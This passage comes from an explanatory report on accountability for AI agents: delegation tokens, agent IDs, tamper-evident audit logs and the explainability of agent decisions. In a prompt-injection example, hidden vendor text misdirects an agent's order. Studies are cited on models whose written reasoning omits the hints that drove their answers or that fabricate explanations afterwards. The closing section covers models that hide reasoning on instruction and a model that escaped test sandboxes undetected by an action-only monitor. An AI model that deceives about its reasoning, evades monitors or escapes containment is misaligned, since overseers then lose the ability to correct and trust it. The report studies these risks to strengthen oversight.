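1. The employee logs in to an identity provider, here the manufacturer's login system, which issues a token describing the employee.
2. The employee registers the agent with the provider, or software does so automatically. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and possibly a description of its abilities and limits.
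3. The employee signs a delegation token. It contains references to the other two tokens, so nobody can transfer it to another agent. It also contains the scope (valve orders up to €5,000), an expiry date and an address for checking whether the employee has revoked it.
4. The agent sends the tokens to the vendor with its order.
5. The vendor's system checks the signatures, the expiry date and any revocation, and whether the order is within the scope. If a check fails, it rejects the order.

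The last step enforces the limit only if the vendor runs the check, and South and colleagues acknowledge that relying on outsiders in this way creates a point of failure. The manufacturer should therefore also check the limit at its own gate. Tokens can also be stolen, and a plain token works for whoever presents it. NIST recommends protocols that also require the sender to prove possession of a private key, so that a copied token is useless without the key.

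### From the agent to a sub-agent

Suppose the procurement agent now creates a sub-agent to deal with one vendor. The procurement agent should pass on no more authority than it has, and preferably less. The sub-agent should get the same €5,000 or a lower sum, the same expiry date or an earlier one, and permission to deal only with that vendor.

In South and colleagues' version, the second agent reads the first one's instructions and replies with a structured list of the permissions it infers from them, which the user or the first agent approves. This still depends partly on how a model interprets ordinary language. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a stricter format used by MolTrust, the company Kroehl works for. Each authorisation is a structured file that lists permitted and forbidden web addresses, a maximum value per transaction, a maximum number of actions per hour, an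 expiry date and a rule on further delegation. A delegated authorisation can only narrow the one it came from, and any recipient can trace the chain back to the original issuer.

However, narrowing each token does not cap total spending. If the procurement agent gives two sub-agents €5,000 each, neither has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend €10,000. To enforce the employee's €5,000 limit, the software that issues the tokens has to divide that amount among the sub-agents, or a gate has to keep a running total of spending under the original delegation.

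### Identifiers and registries

A token for one vendor's shop is of little use elsewhere. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an OAuth token can't link an agent's activity across services, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

An earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), would give each running agent an ID that works across services. The ID consists of a unique identifier and attributes such as documentation of the system, past incidents, and the IDs of the agents that created it or that it created. In the paper's example, a user's agent creates several sub-agents to make scam calls, possibly through different AI companies. If the telephone service records each sub-agent's ID, investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

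Such an ID is reliable only if nobody can alter it in transit, forge its issuer's signature, or attach it to a different agent. Existing cryptography can largely deal with these attacks, but it can't ensure that the ID's attributes are true. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

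The same paper separates an agent's ID from identity binding, which ties the agent to a person or company that can answer for it. It compares the two to number plates and vehicle registries. Other drivers see the plate, and an authority can find the owner when it has reason to.

### NIST's paper and the current protocols

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper that NIST released in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. They ask how to grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. They do not cover external agents from untrusted sources, which are the vendor's problem in the running example.

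The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo's announcement of a conference talk on 10 November, still described the demonstration as planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September and published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

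Several protocols cover parts of the problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and uses OAuth to authorise access. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes a card listing its capabilities and how others must authenticate to it. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that delegations made through A2A carry real authority but lack a cryptographically verifiable chain of accountability.

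Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a mandate that either sets conditions for a later purchase or approves an exact basket and price.

The standards for authorising agents are less settled. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals both called AAuth, a third effort at the Internet Engineering Task Force, and many smaller drafts.

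None of the following adoption figures measures how many agents can prove who authorised them. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), a paper about the Agentverse platform, cites more than 36,000 agents registered there by March 2026. Kroehl cites a marketplace where 69,000 bots made 165 million transactions worth $50 million, but he adds that they had no shared trust layer. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1, but that ratio includes ordinary service accounts and API tokens.

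### Four hard cases

Suppose the manufacturer and a competitor run procurement agents on the same language model. A vendor can't tell from the model's name which of them placed an order. Two agents in the same company can also behave differently, for instance because one has read a web page with hidden instructions. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore assigns IDs to instances, where an instance is roughly one user and one interaction history. Each ID has one part for the system and one for the instance. A service can use the first to find every agent affected by a flaw in the system, and the second to block a single hijacked agent.

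If the software company rewrites the agent's prompt overnight, the agent keeps its key and its delegation token, so it still passes every check, even if it now behaves differently. Chan and colleagues would assign a new system identifier when the underlying model changes, but they list the prompt only as a possible attribute. The provider could include a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt in the agent's token, so that any edit invalidates the token. This would detect the edit without showing whether it matters, and it would not cover the agent's memory, which changes as the agent works. Oswal and Cadeddu describe the same problem with software components. If someone replaced one with a compromised version, the system would still identify and authorise the agent as before.

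If the agent uses the employee's login, every log shows the employee, and the agent can do everything the employee can. NIST says this is common and adds that an agent running under the employee's account on the employee's own computer also impersonates them. The manufacturer can issue its agents separate credentials, but an online shop has much less control because it may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. The FIDO standards body is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

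The hardest case is an unregistered agent. Anyone can download a model with published weights and run it as an agent on their own computer, with no company involved to assign an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that issues IDs to such users, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get security certificates. This would help people who want an ID, but a scammer has no reason to request one and might use someone else's.

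A supplier portal for registered businesses can enforce identification by refusing every request that lacks a valid credential. A public online shop that did the same would turn away its human customers, and an agent that operates a web browser can pass for one of them. Chan and colleagues propose CAPTCHA-like tests as an interim measure but concede that software is getting better at passing them. No one has yet implemented a way to identify every agent on the open web.

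A company searching for unregistered agents has to rely on estimates. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest comparing the agents that appear in code, in deployment records and among issued credentials. A running program with a credential but no matching code deserves attention. They have built a separate tool for this comparison but have not yet added it to their running system.

### What a valid credential does not prove

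Suppose hidden text on a dishonest vendor's web page leads the agent to order valves of the wrong diameter for €4,900. The order comes from the registered agent, the employee's signature is genuine, and the amount is within the limit. The vendor can prove that the employee authorised the agent to order valves for up to €5,000, but not that the employee wanted these valves, because the employee signed before this order existed.

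The mismatch can also arise when the employee grants the permission. South and colleagues suggest using a language model to translate a user's plain instructions into formal rules, which the user then reviews. They warn that the user may miss a subtle error, in which case the token would be valid proof of a permission the user did not mean to give.

A narrower scope leaves less room for unwanted orders. The employee could specify the vendor, the type of valve and the quantity, or sign the exact order, as Google's payment protocol allows. The signature would prove that the employee approved this purchase, but not that they had read it carefully. A person would also have to sign every order, and NIST warns that frequent requests condition people to click "allow" by reflex.

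### The privacy objection

Giving every agent a permanent identifier would also create a record of what people do through their agents. South and colleagues note that an identity provider, such as Google, could track a user's agents across services. *IDs for AI Systems* compares the risk to tracking by cookies and adds that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowing.

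One reply is that an identifier need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. This would protect the user from the vendor, but it would also create a store of names that hackers could steal or a government could demand.

Another reply is to use verifiable credentials, a signed format that allows selective disclosure. An agent could then prove that it may spend €5,000 without revealing the employee's name. It could also use a different pseudonym with each service, so that services couldn't combine their records. But investigators would trace the scam calls by combining records, so full protection against tracking would remove much of the reason for identifiers that work across services. As a compromise, an intermediary could link the pseudonyms when there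 is a legal reason, but this brings back the risk of a central store.

The objection is therefore strong against a universal requirement and much weaker against a limited one. The manufacturer loses little if its agent identifies itself, since a purchase order already names the company and need not name the employee. Someone who uses an agent to look up an illness or contact a journalist could lose a great deal. Chan and colleagues also oppose universal requirements. They would concentrate IDs where agents can have a large effect, such as when making large payments or contacting people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, possibly with a limit on the number of requests.

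## Auditability: reconstructing what an agent did

Suppose the manufacturer's accountant finds a €16,400 order for 400 valves. Any order above €10,000 needs a director's signature. The agent's credential proves that the agent placed the order, but not whether a director signed it or what the agent had tried before. To find out, an auditor needs a record of the run.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal: someone can determine whether the system followed its rules and who was responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing and judging the agent's behaviour from that evidence.

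Auditability also differs from observability and monitoring. Observability tools show engineers data from a running system, such as its prompts, tool calls and delays, so that they can find faults. Monitoring means watching such data during operation to react to trouble. Neither needs evidence that would hold up in a dispute. An engineer's dashboard may show that the ordering tool answered in 900 milliseconds without an error, but not who approved the order. Engineers looking for a bug also have little reason to protect the data from their own colleagues, whereas an auditor may be investigating those colleagues.

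### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an audit should deliver, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is either "comply" or "violate", r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each element requires the record to have a different quality, which gives five dimensions of auditability.

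| Dimension | The auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary details present for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle; time from a violation to its discovery |
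| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the principal; average length of the chain |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Strength of the protection; time needed to verify it |

Most dimensions need two measures because a log can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, if a log lists every database query but omits the search terms and results, an auditor can't reconstruct any of the actions even though the log contains them all. Similarly, a log that covers 90% of a run's phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

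Lifecycle coverage is the easiest dimension to overlook. In the paper's example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the recipient reports the next day that the email disclosed something it should not have. The log contains the query and the sent email, but it omits three events: a policy check blocked the agent's first version, the agent changed the text, and a person approved the second version. Without these entries, the auditor cannot tell whether the email was an ordinary one or a retry that got around the block, and would not know to ask the person who approved it whether they knew about the block.

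Logging refusals, retries and approvals as separate events solves most of this. But if a phase is missing from the log, it may have gone unrecorded or it may not have occurred. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but treat the measurement as an open problem.

Attributing responsibility for an action requires a record of the whole chain that led to it. Suppose the procurement agent hands a task to a sub-agent, which loads another company's skill, and the skill calls a supplier's database. If the log contains only the database call, the auditor can identify the program that made it but not the agent that started the task or why the skill was used. A delegation token shows only who was allowed to act.

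A run counts as auditable if it reaches a chosen minimum on each dimension. The paper gives no guidance on where to set these minimums, and it offers only an informal argument that five dimensions are enough. Auditability also depends on which rules are being checked. A log that is sufficient for checking spending limits may be useless for checking what the agent told its vendors.

### When one field is missing

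The framework covers only structural rules, such as "this tool requires prior approval", which a program can check against recorded facts. A check has three possible results: the run complied, the run violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to determine which. Nian and colleagues call the third result undecidable and write it as ⊥. It comes only from missing data and is unrelated to the undecidability in Rice's theorem.

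Their main proposition is that the result is ⊥ if even one field that a rule requires is missing from the entries for every step of the run that could supply it.

Suppose the log records the time, vendor and amount of each purchase order, plus an "approved" field, which contains "yes" for the €16,400 order. The format has no field for the approver, so an auditor cannot tell whether a director signed or the employee who started the task clicked the button. The same is true of any order above €10,000, and more entries in the same format would not help. If the format had an approver field and it were empty, the auditor would at least have evidence of a violation.

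The paper calls this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definition of a decidable rule. That definition is slightly too strict. A €4,000 order complies with the rule whoever approved it, yet under the definition the missing field makes the rule undecidable for that order too. Even so, a company should write its rules first, list the fields each one needs, and then choose a log format, because nobody can later add a field to entries that were logged without it. An auditor can ask the director, but would then be relying on testimony instead of a record.

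Auditors also need to know which rules applied when the agent acted. Otherwise they may judge a January order by a limit the company introduced in February. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues stores the matching rule with each decision, along with a fingerprint of the policy then in force. Oswal and Cadeddu keep every old version of an action's definition, and each entry in their log points to the version that applied.

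A log can also hold the model's written reasoning, but whether that reasoning is truthful is a separate problem of explainability.

### Building a tamper-evident log

In an ordinary database, anyone with write access can replace the employee's name with the director's and leave no trace. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable. Engineers build one from two standard tools, hash functions and digital signatures.

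A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the previous fingerprint:

h_i = H(e_i, h_(i−1))

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Take three entries. In e_1 the agent requests approval for the €16,400 order, in e_2 the employee approves it, and in e_3 the agent sends the order. The log then stores

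h_1 = H(e_1, h_0), h_2 = H(e_2, h_1), h_3 = H(e_3, h_2)

Suppose someone changes e_2 so that the director appears to have approved the order. An auditor who recomputes the entry's hash gets a value that differs from the stored h_2. The tamperer can replace h_2 with the new value, but h_3 was computed from the old h_2, so the mismatch moves to the third entry. The tamperer therefore has to replace h_2 and every later hash to hide the change.

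Recomputing the later hashes takes little time. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate built into an operating system, measured 0.73 microseconds for writing one chained audit entry. At that speed, a tamperer could rebuild a million entries in under a second. Hashing requires no secret, so a hash chain alone protects only against someone who cannot replace the later hashes.

To close this gap, the logging program signs each hash, or a batch of them, with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A tamperer without the private key can still recompute the hashes but cannot sign them. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on a scale from 0 to 3: no protection (0), append-only storage (1), a hash chain (2), and signatures (3). Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

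An agent should not hold the key that signs its log entries, because it could then forge its own trail. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, the platform that manages the agents signs the entries instead. Whoever runs the platform could still forge them.

### What the operator can still do

An operator who controls both the database and the signing key can rewrite and re-sign the whole chain, and every check will pass. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge this about their own product. The operator can also delete the newest entries without breaking any of the remaining links, or configure the system never to log certain events. A signature proves only that the holder of the key signed the record. The highest level on the scale in *Auditable Agents* therefore does not protect against a dishonest operator.

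The manufacturer can make rewriting detectable by giving the latest hash to someone else. Suppose it sends the hash to an outside auditor every evening. If it later changes an entry from March, the hashes from that entry onwards change too and no longer match the auditor's copies. If it deletes entries from the end, the chain no longer reaches the last hash it sent. The manufacturer can still make either change, but the auditor will notice. Any customer who kept an earlier export of the log can make the same comparison.

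Entries made since the hash was last lodged are unprotected, so the interval matters. Lodging the hash also doesn't help with events that were never logged. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) quotes a draft internet standard on whether every relevant action produced a record, a question that "no check of records can answer". The answer has to come from outside the log. An auditor can find missing purchase orders by comparing the log with the vendors' copies, but when an agent reads a file it should not have read, there is no such copy to compare. Verifiability concerns how a company can prove to outsiders that its controls ran at all.

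### Entries lost by accident

Entries can also be lost by accident. If a gate allows an order and the database crashes before saving the entry, the order goes out with no record, and the shortened chain still verifies.

Shaw tested a gate that prevents this by committing each decision to a hash chain before answering the agent. If the gate can't write the entry, it returns an error instead of a decision. Shaw ran it five times without faults and five times with each of 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database, a cut network connection or a full disk. A separate program compared the chain with the answers the requesting programs received. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a requester was in the chain exactly once.

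To check that this comparison could detect a loss, Shaw also let the database confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed the database. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that requesters had already received, and the chain passed verification every time.

For an action that has to pass the gate, "no action without a record" is therefore an enforced property, at least against the faults Shaw tested. Enforcing it limits speed, because each entry has to wait for the previous one. On the laptop Shaw used, the gate could handle a median of about 58 decisions per second for one customer before delays grew too long. That is ample for a procurement agent but could be too slow for a company with thousands of agents. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a faster design, which saves the entry in a queue and signs it shortly afterwards. Someone could alter the entry undetected before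 it is signed, so they regard the choice as a security decision.

The guarantee also depends on configuration. In the product Shaw tested, if the gate doesn't respond, the agent by default proceeds and records only that it acted without a decision.

An entry for a permitted action also does not prove that the action took place. In the same runs, 287 requests received no answer although the gate had recorded a decision. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second limit, when a cautious agent would already have given up. An auditor who wants to know whether an order went out needs a second entry, written after the call, that records the ordering system's reply.

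### Three studies of agent auditability

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies, each using a tool they developed. They acknowledge this and call for independent replication.

The first study scanned six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. It used the scanner described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), which examines an agent's code and configuration without running the agent. The scanner reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

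These are counts of possible security flaws, and the study did not measure how much of a run an auditor could reconstruct. The researchers argue that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible if an injected command can reach the log, but a separate gate can record an injected command accurately. The raw count also needs caution, because the scanner put only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier. The researchers later ran a newer version on the AI assistant OpenClaw, and automated sorting dismissed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a rival tool, reports that the scanner found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a program for building agents. The scan results are good evidence that public agent code often lacks checks on tool inputs, but they provide little evidence about auditability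 itself.

The second study tested Aegis, a gate that examines each tool call before it runs. Aegis extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk, applies the company's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. It writes each decision to a signed hash chain. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were below about 23 milliseconds. These delays are negligible compared with the one to thirty seconds a language model typically takes to respond.

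This shows that a gate can check calls and produce signed records quickly enough for practical use. The perfect score on 48 attacks is weaker evidence that the gate would block others. Even if those 48 were a random sample of all attacks, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of blocking them all. They were not a random sample, and an attacker who knows the gate can look for something it misses. False alarms could also become a nuisance, since an agent that makes 40 calls per task would trigger one on about every second task. The records identify the program that made each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it, and nobody used them for a complete audit.

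The third study, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), is about what an auditor can find out when the logs are gone and only the final text remains. In its method, each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities from which its model picks the next token (a word or part of a word). An auditor who holds all the keys can compute which key best fits each stretch of text, and thus which agent probably wrote it.

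They tested this on two tasks. In the first, groups of four to six agents produced a joint text, and the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the text alone got less than a third right. Two existing watermarking methods reached 74% to 84%, so the improvement over those is modest.

The second task, naming the agent to blame for a failure, was much harder. Even with intact transcripts, three procedures based on language models named the right agent in only 33% to 54% of cases. After the researchers removed the agents' names, accuracy fell to 21.5% to 24.5% with the hidden signal and 0% to 4.2% without it. The signal therefore recovered about half of the accuracy lost by removing the names.

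The method also requires every agent to apply its key while it writes. Heavy rewriting degrades the signal, and the experiments did not cover deliberate forgery. The method could help an investigator decide where to look but could not support a finding against anyone.

The results on intact transcripts matter more for ordinary audits. A gate's log can show exactly which agent made a call if each agent has its own credential. But determining which agent caused a failure requires judging the whole run, and automated methods can only estimate the answer, even with a complete transcript.

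### Logging standards

If each vendor chooses which fields to log, it also decides which rules its customers can check. A common standard could specify the fields instead, and several are being developed.

ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard for logging in AI systems in general. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, and companies are supposed to use it with a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it reached the final draft stage in spring 2026. DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging*, gives it the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft.

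Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and that the European logging draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and adds the link to the AI Act, including the automatic logging that Article 12 requires. According to VDE, the European draft sets requirements for how to implement logging, how to choose events based on risk, and which events the deployer needs for monitoring. Choosing events by risk is sensible for a standard that has to cover both medical scanners and procurement agents, but it leaves the provider to work out which fields an agent's log needs.

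OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting operating data from software, records each operation as a span with a start, an end and named attributes. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardise the attribute names for agents, and a companion document does the same for calls to a language model. With common names, one program can read the traces of agents from different vendors. Both documents still have the status "Development", so names may change, and anyone who checks an old log has to know which version it used. The conventions are meant for observability and do not make a log tamper-evident, so a company that wants tamper evidence has to copy the spans into a protected store.

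At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, a proposal called AUDIT would start joint work on audit records for agents, but Shaw notes that it does not yet have a working group. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft by Sharif of the company CyberSecAI, proposes a record with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the kind of action, the outcome and a level of trust. SHA-256 hashes link the records, and signatures are optional. According to Shaw, the draft requires a record before any high-risk action and, since its latest revision, also includes signed statements of completeness. These statements can help catch an operator in a lie, but they cannot show that the log is complete.

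### Full logs and data protection

A log that satisfies an auditor may contain a lot of personal data. The procurement agent's log includes salespeople's names and everything they wrote to the agent. A customer service agent's log could include details of customers' illnesses, debts and family disputes. As Nannini and colleagues point out, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, while the AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping the logs of high-risk systems.

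One response is to log less. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues records the names of attributes but not their values. Oswal and Cadeddu do the same when an agent attempts an action unknown to their system, because nobody has yet determined which of its values are sensitive. Their table has no column for values, so no one can store one by mistake. But some rules cannot be checked without the values. For example, if the log shows only that an order had an amount, an auditor cannot tell whether it complied with the €10,000 limit.

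If the gate checked the limit when the agent placed the order but recorded only the result, the auditor could not verify that result.

Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The usual solution is to store the text of an email separately and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the text without breaking the chain. While the text exists, the hash proves that nobody has altered it. Short or predictable text needs extra protection, because someone could work out a hashed name by hashing every name on a staff list and looking for a match. Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing prevents this.

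After the deletion, no one can check what the email said. Restricting access to the full log reduces the harm without losing the evidence, but the company still holds the data, and someone could steal them or a court could demand them. Nian and colleagues list such measures as plausible but say they have not established which of them preserve enough detail for an audit. The conflict between privacy and auditing is manageable for rules on amounts, vendors and approvals, because the necessary fields contain little personal data. But when a rule governs what an agent may say to people, the evidence is itself personal data, and no known technique removes the conflict.

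### Keeping a record and reading it

A log reveals a violation only when a person or a program examines it. Nian and colleagues measure the delay between a violation and the moment someone can establish it from the record, but they do not consider this delay when deciding whether a system is auditable. A system can therefore meet their definition even if its violations go unnoticed for months. In one such delay, Anthropic took about two months to detect and report a false tip that one of its models had sent to a police website.

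One reason is the volume of events. Shaw cites a system called Soei that logged 42,398 events across 45 coding-agent sessions, or more than 900 per session. At its reported speed, Soei can verify the links between all of them in about a third of a second. A person who spent five seconds on each event would need almost 59 hours. Verifying the links also shows only that nobody has changed the entries, which can still record many violations.

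Programs can check structural rules continuously, so an order above €10,000 with no director's name in its entry could raise an alarm within seconds. For rules that call for judgment, such as a ban on the agent misleading vendors, an automatic check gives only an estimate. But a company can have people review the entries most likely to matter, such as refusals followed by a successful retry, or approvals given within a second or two.

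The checking program can fail as well. Oswal and Cadeddu report that the program meant to verify their log checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. They also found a list of alerts that no program was evaluating. In both cases the system treated the absence of an error as a sign of health, so a disconnected checker looked the same as a working one. Shaw's deliberately weakened database suggests that a company can address this by regularly putting a known violation into a test copy of the log and treating the checker as working only if it raises the alarm.

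## Explainability: establishing why an agent acted

The procurement agent ranked vendor C last, even though C quoted the lowest of three prices for the valves, at €39 each. When vendor C asks why, the manufacturer can see in its log that the agent read all three quotes and drafted an order to vendor B, but not what made the model prefer B.

### Three meanings of "explanation"

In rules and in engineering, "explainability" can mean at least three things. A causal account identifies what in the model and its input produced the output. A justification gives reasons that a person can check and dispute, such as "we require a 24-month warranty and you offer 12". A replay runs the agent again on the recorded inputs and gets the same ranking.

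Each can exist without the others. The warranty may be a good reason to reject C under the manufacturer's purchasing policy, even if the model actually favoured B because B's quote came first. A replay can reproduce a ranking that nobody understands. A complete causal account might consist of billions of multiplications, which would not give C a reason it could dispute.

The EU's duties seem to require mainly a justification. Article 13 of the AI Act covers whether a deployer can interpret the output, and Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither requires a replay or a description of the model's internals. But the justification also has to be true of the decision, because a letter that cites the warranty gets the main elements wrong if the order of the quotes decided the matter.

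The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring. It held that the person concerned is entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula does not satisfy this right. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. This is a modest causal account, since it covers which inputs mattered but not how the model processed them.

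Article 86 gives vendor C no rights because the procurement agent is not high-risk, but a rejected loan applicant could ask the same question as C.

### Testing visible reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought looks like an explanation of the answer. It is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) breaks faithfulness down into four conditions. Suppose one step in the agent's reasoning is that C's warranty is too short. That step is causally relevant if replacing it with its opposite would change the ranking. The ranking causally depends on the reasoning if the model did not choose B first and justify it afterwards. The reasoning is complete if it leaves out no critical factor, and sound if it follows proper standards, such as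 logic or the company's policy. Barez and colleagues apply soundness less strictly, because a model can describe its own bad reasoning faithfully.

Nobody can simply compare the text with the model's real process, which, as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out, may be extremely complex and hard to determine. Researchers therefore plant a cause that they know about:

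1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

The faithfulness score is the share of switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint, corrected for switches expected by chance.

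The best-known results are from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training on getting correct answers at first made the model mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

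An earlier experiment by Turpin and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues describe, is closer to vendor C's situation. The researchers rearranged the options in the example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the position and justified whatever answer the model had picked. Both models are long obsolete, but a preference for the first quote on a list would be the same kind of influence.

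Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An average score can therefore hide a kind of influence that the model almost never mentions.

Hint tests can also make a model's reasoning look less faithful than it is. Barez and colleagues cite a warning about this from Zaman and Srivastava. A simple hint needs no working out, so the model can use it without writing anything. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at the evaluator METR repeated the test with hints too complicated to use without written reasoning, and that reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them.

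Other tests alter the reasoning itself, by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting a mistake, to see whether the answer changes. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), models vary widely in how much their answers depend on the written reasoning. The dependence is stronger on problems that need more computation and in models trained specifically for reasoning.

Asking the agent afterwards why it acted is no better. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether models acknowledge the influence of reasoning in their own traces, and found that they often fabricate an explanation instead. Even a fluent reply from the agent to vendor C's email would be written after the decision and would not be evidence of how the agent reached it.

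### Newer models need less visible reasoning

Safety researchers often ask for monitorability, a weaker requirement than faithfulness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning can leave out a lot and still help a monitor catch misbehaviour.

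AISI, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

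In one test, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Previously tested models had reached at most about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate study of a wider set of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had previously forecast 30 minutes for the end of the decade.

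In a second test, the institute told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to omit the content, the test does not measure how often models do so in ordinary use.

A third experiment shows how monitoring can fail if the reasoning becomes useless. Models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The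 monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied the causes. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without visible reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

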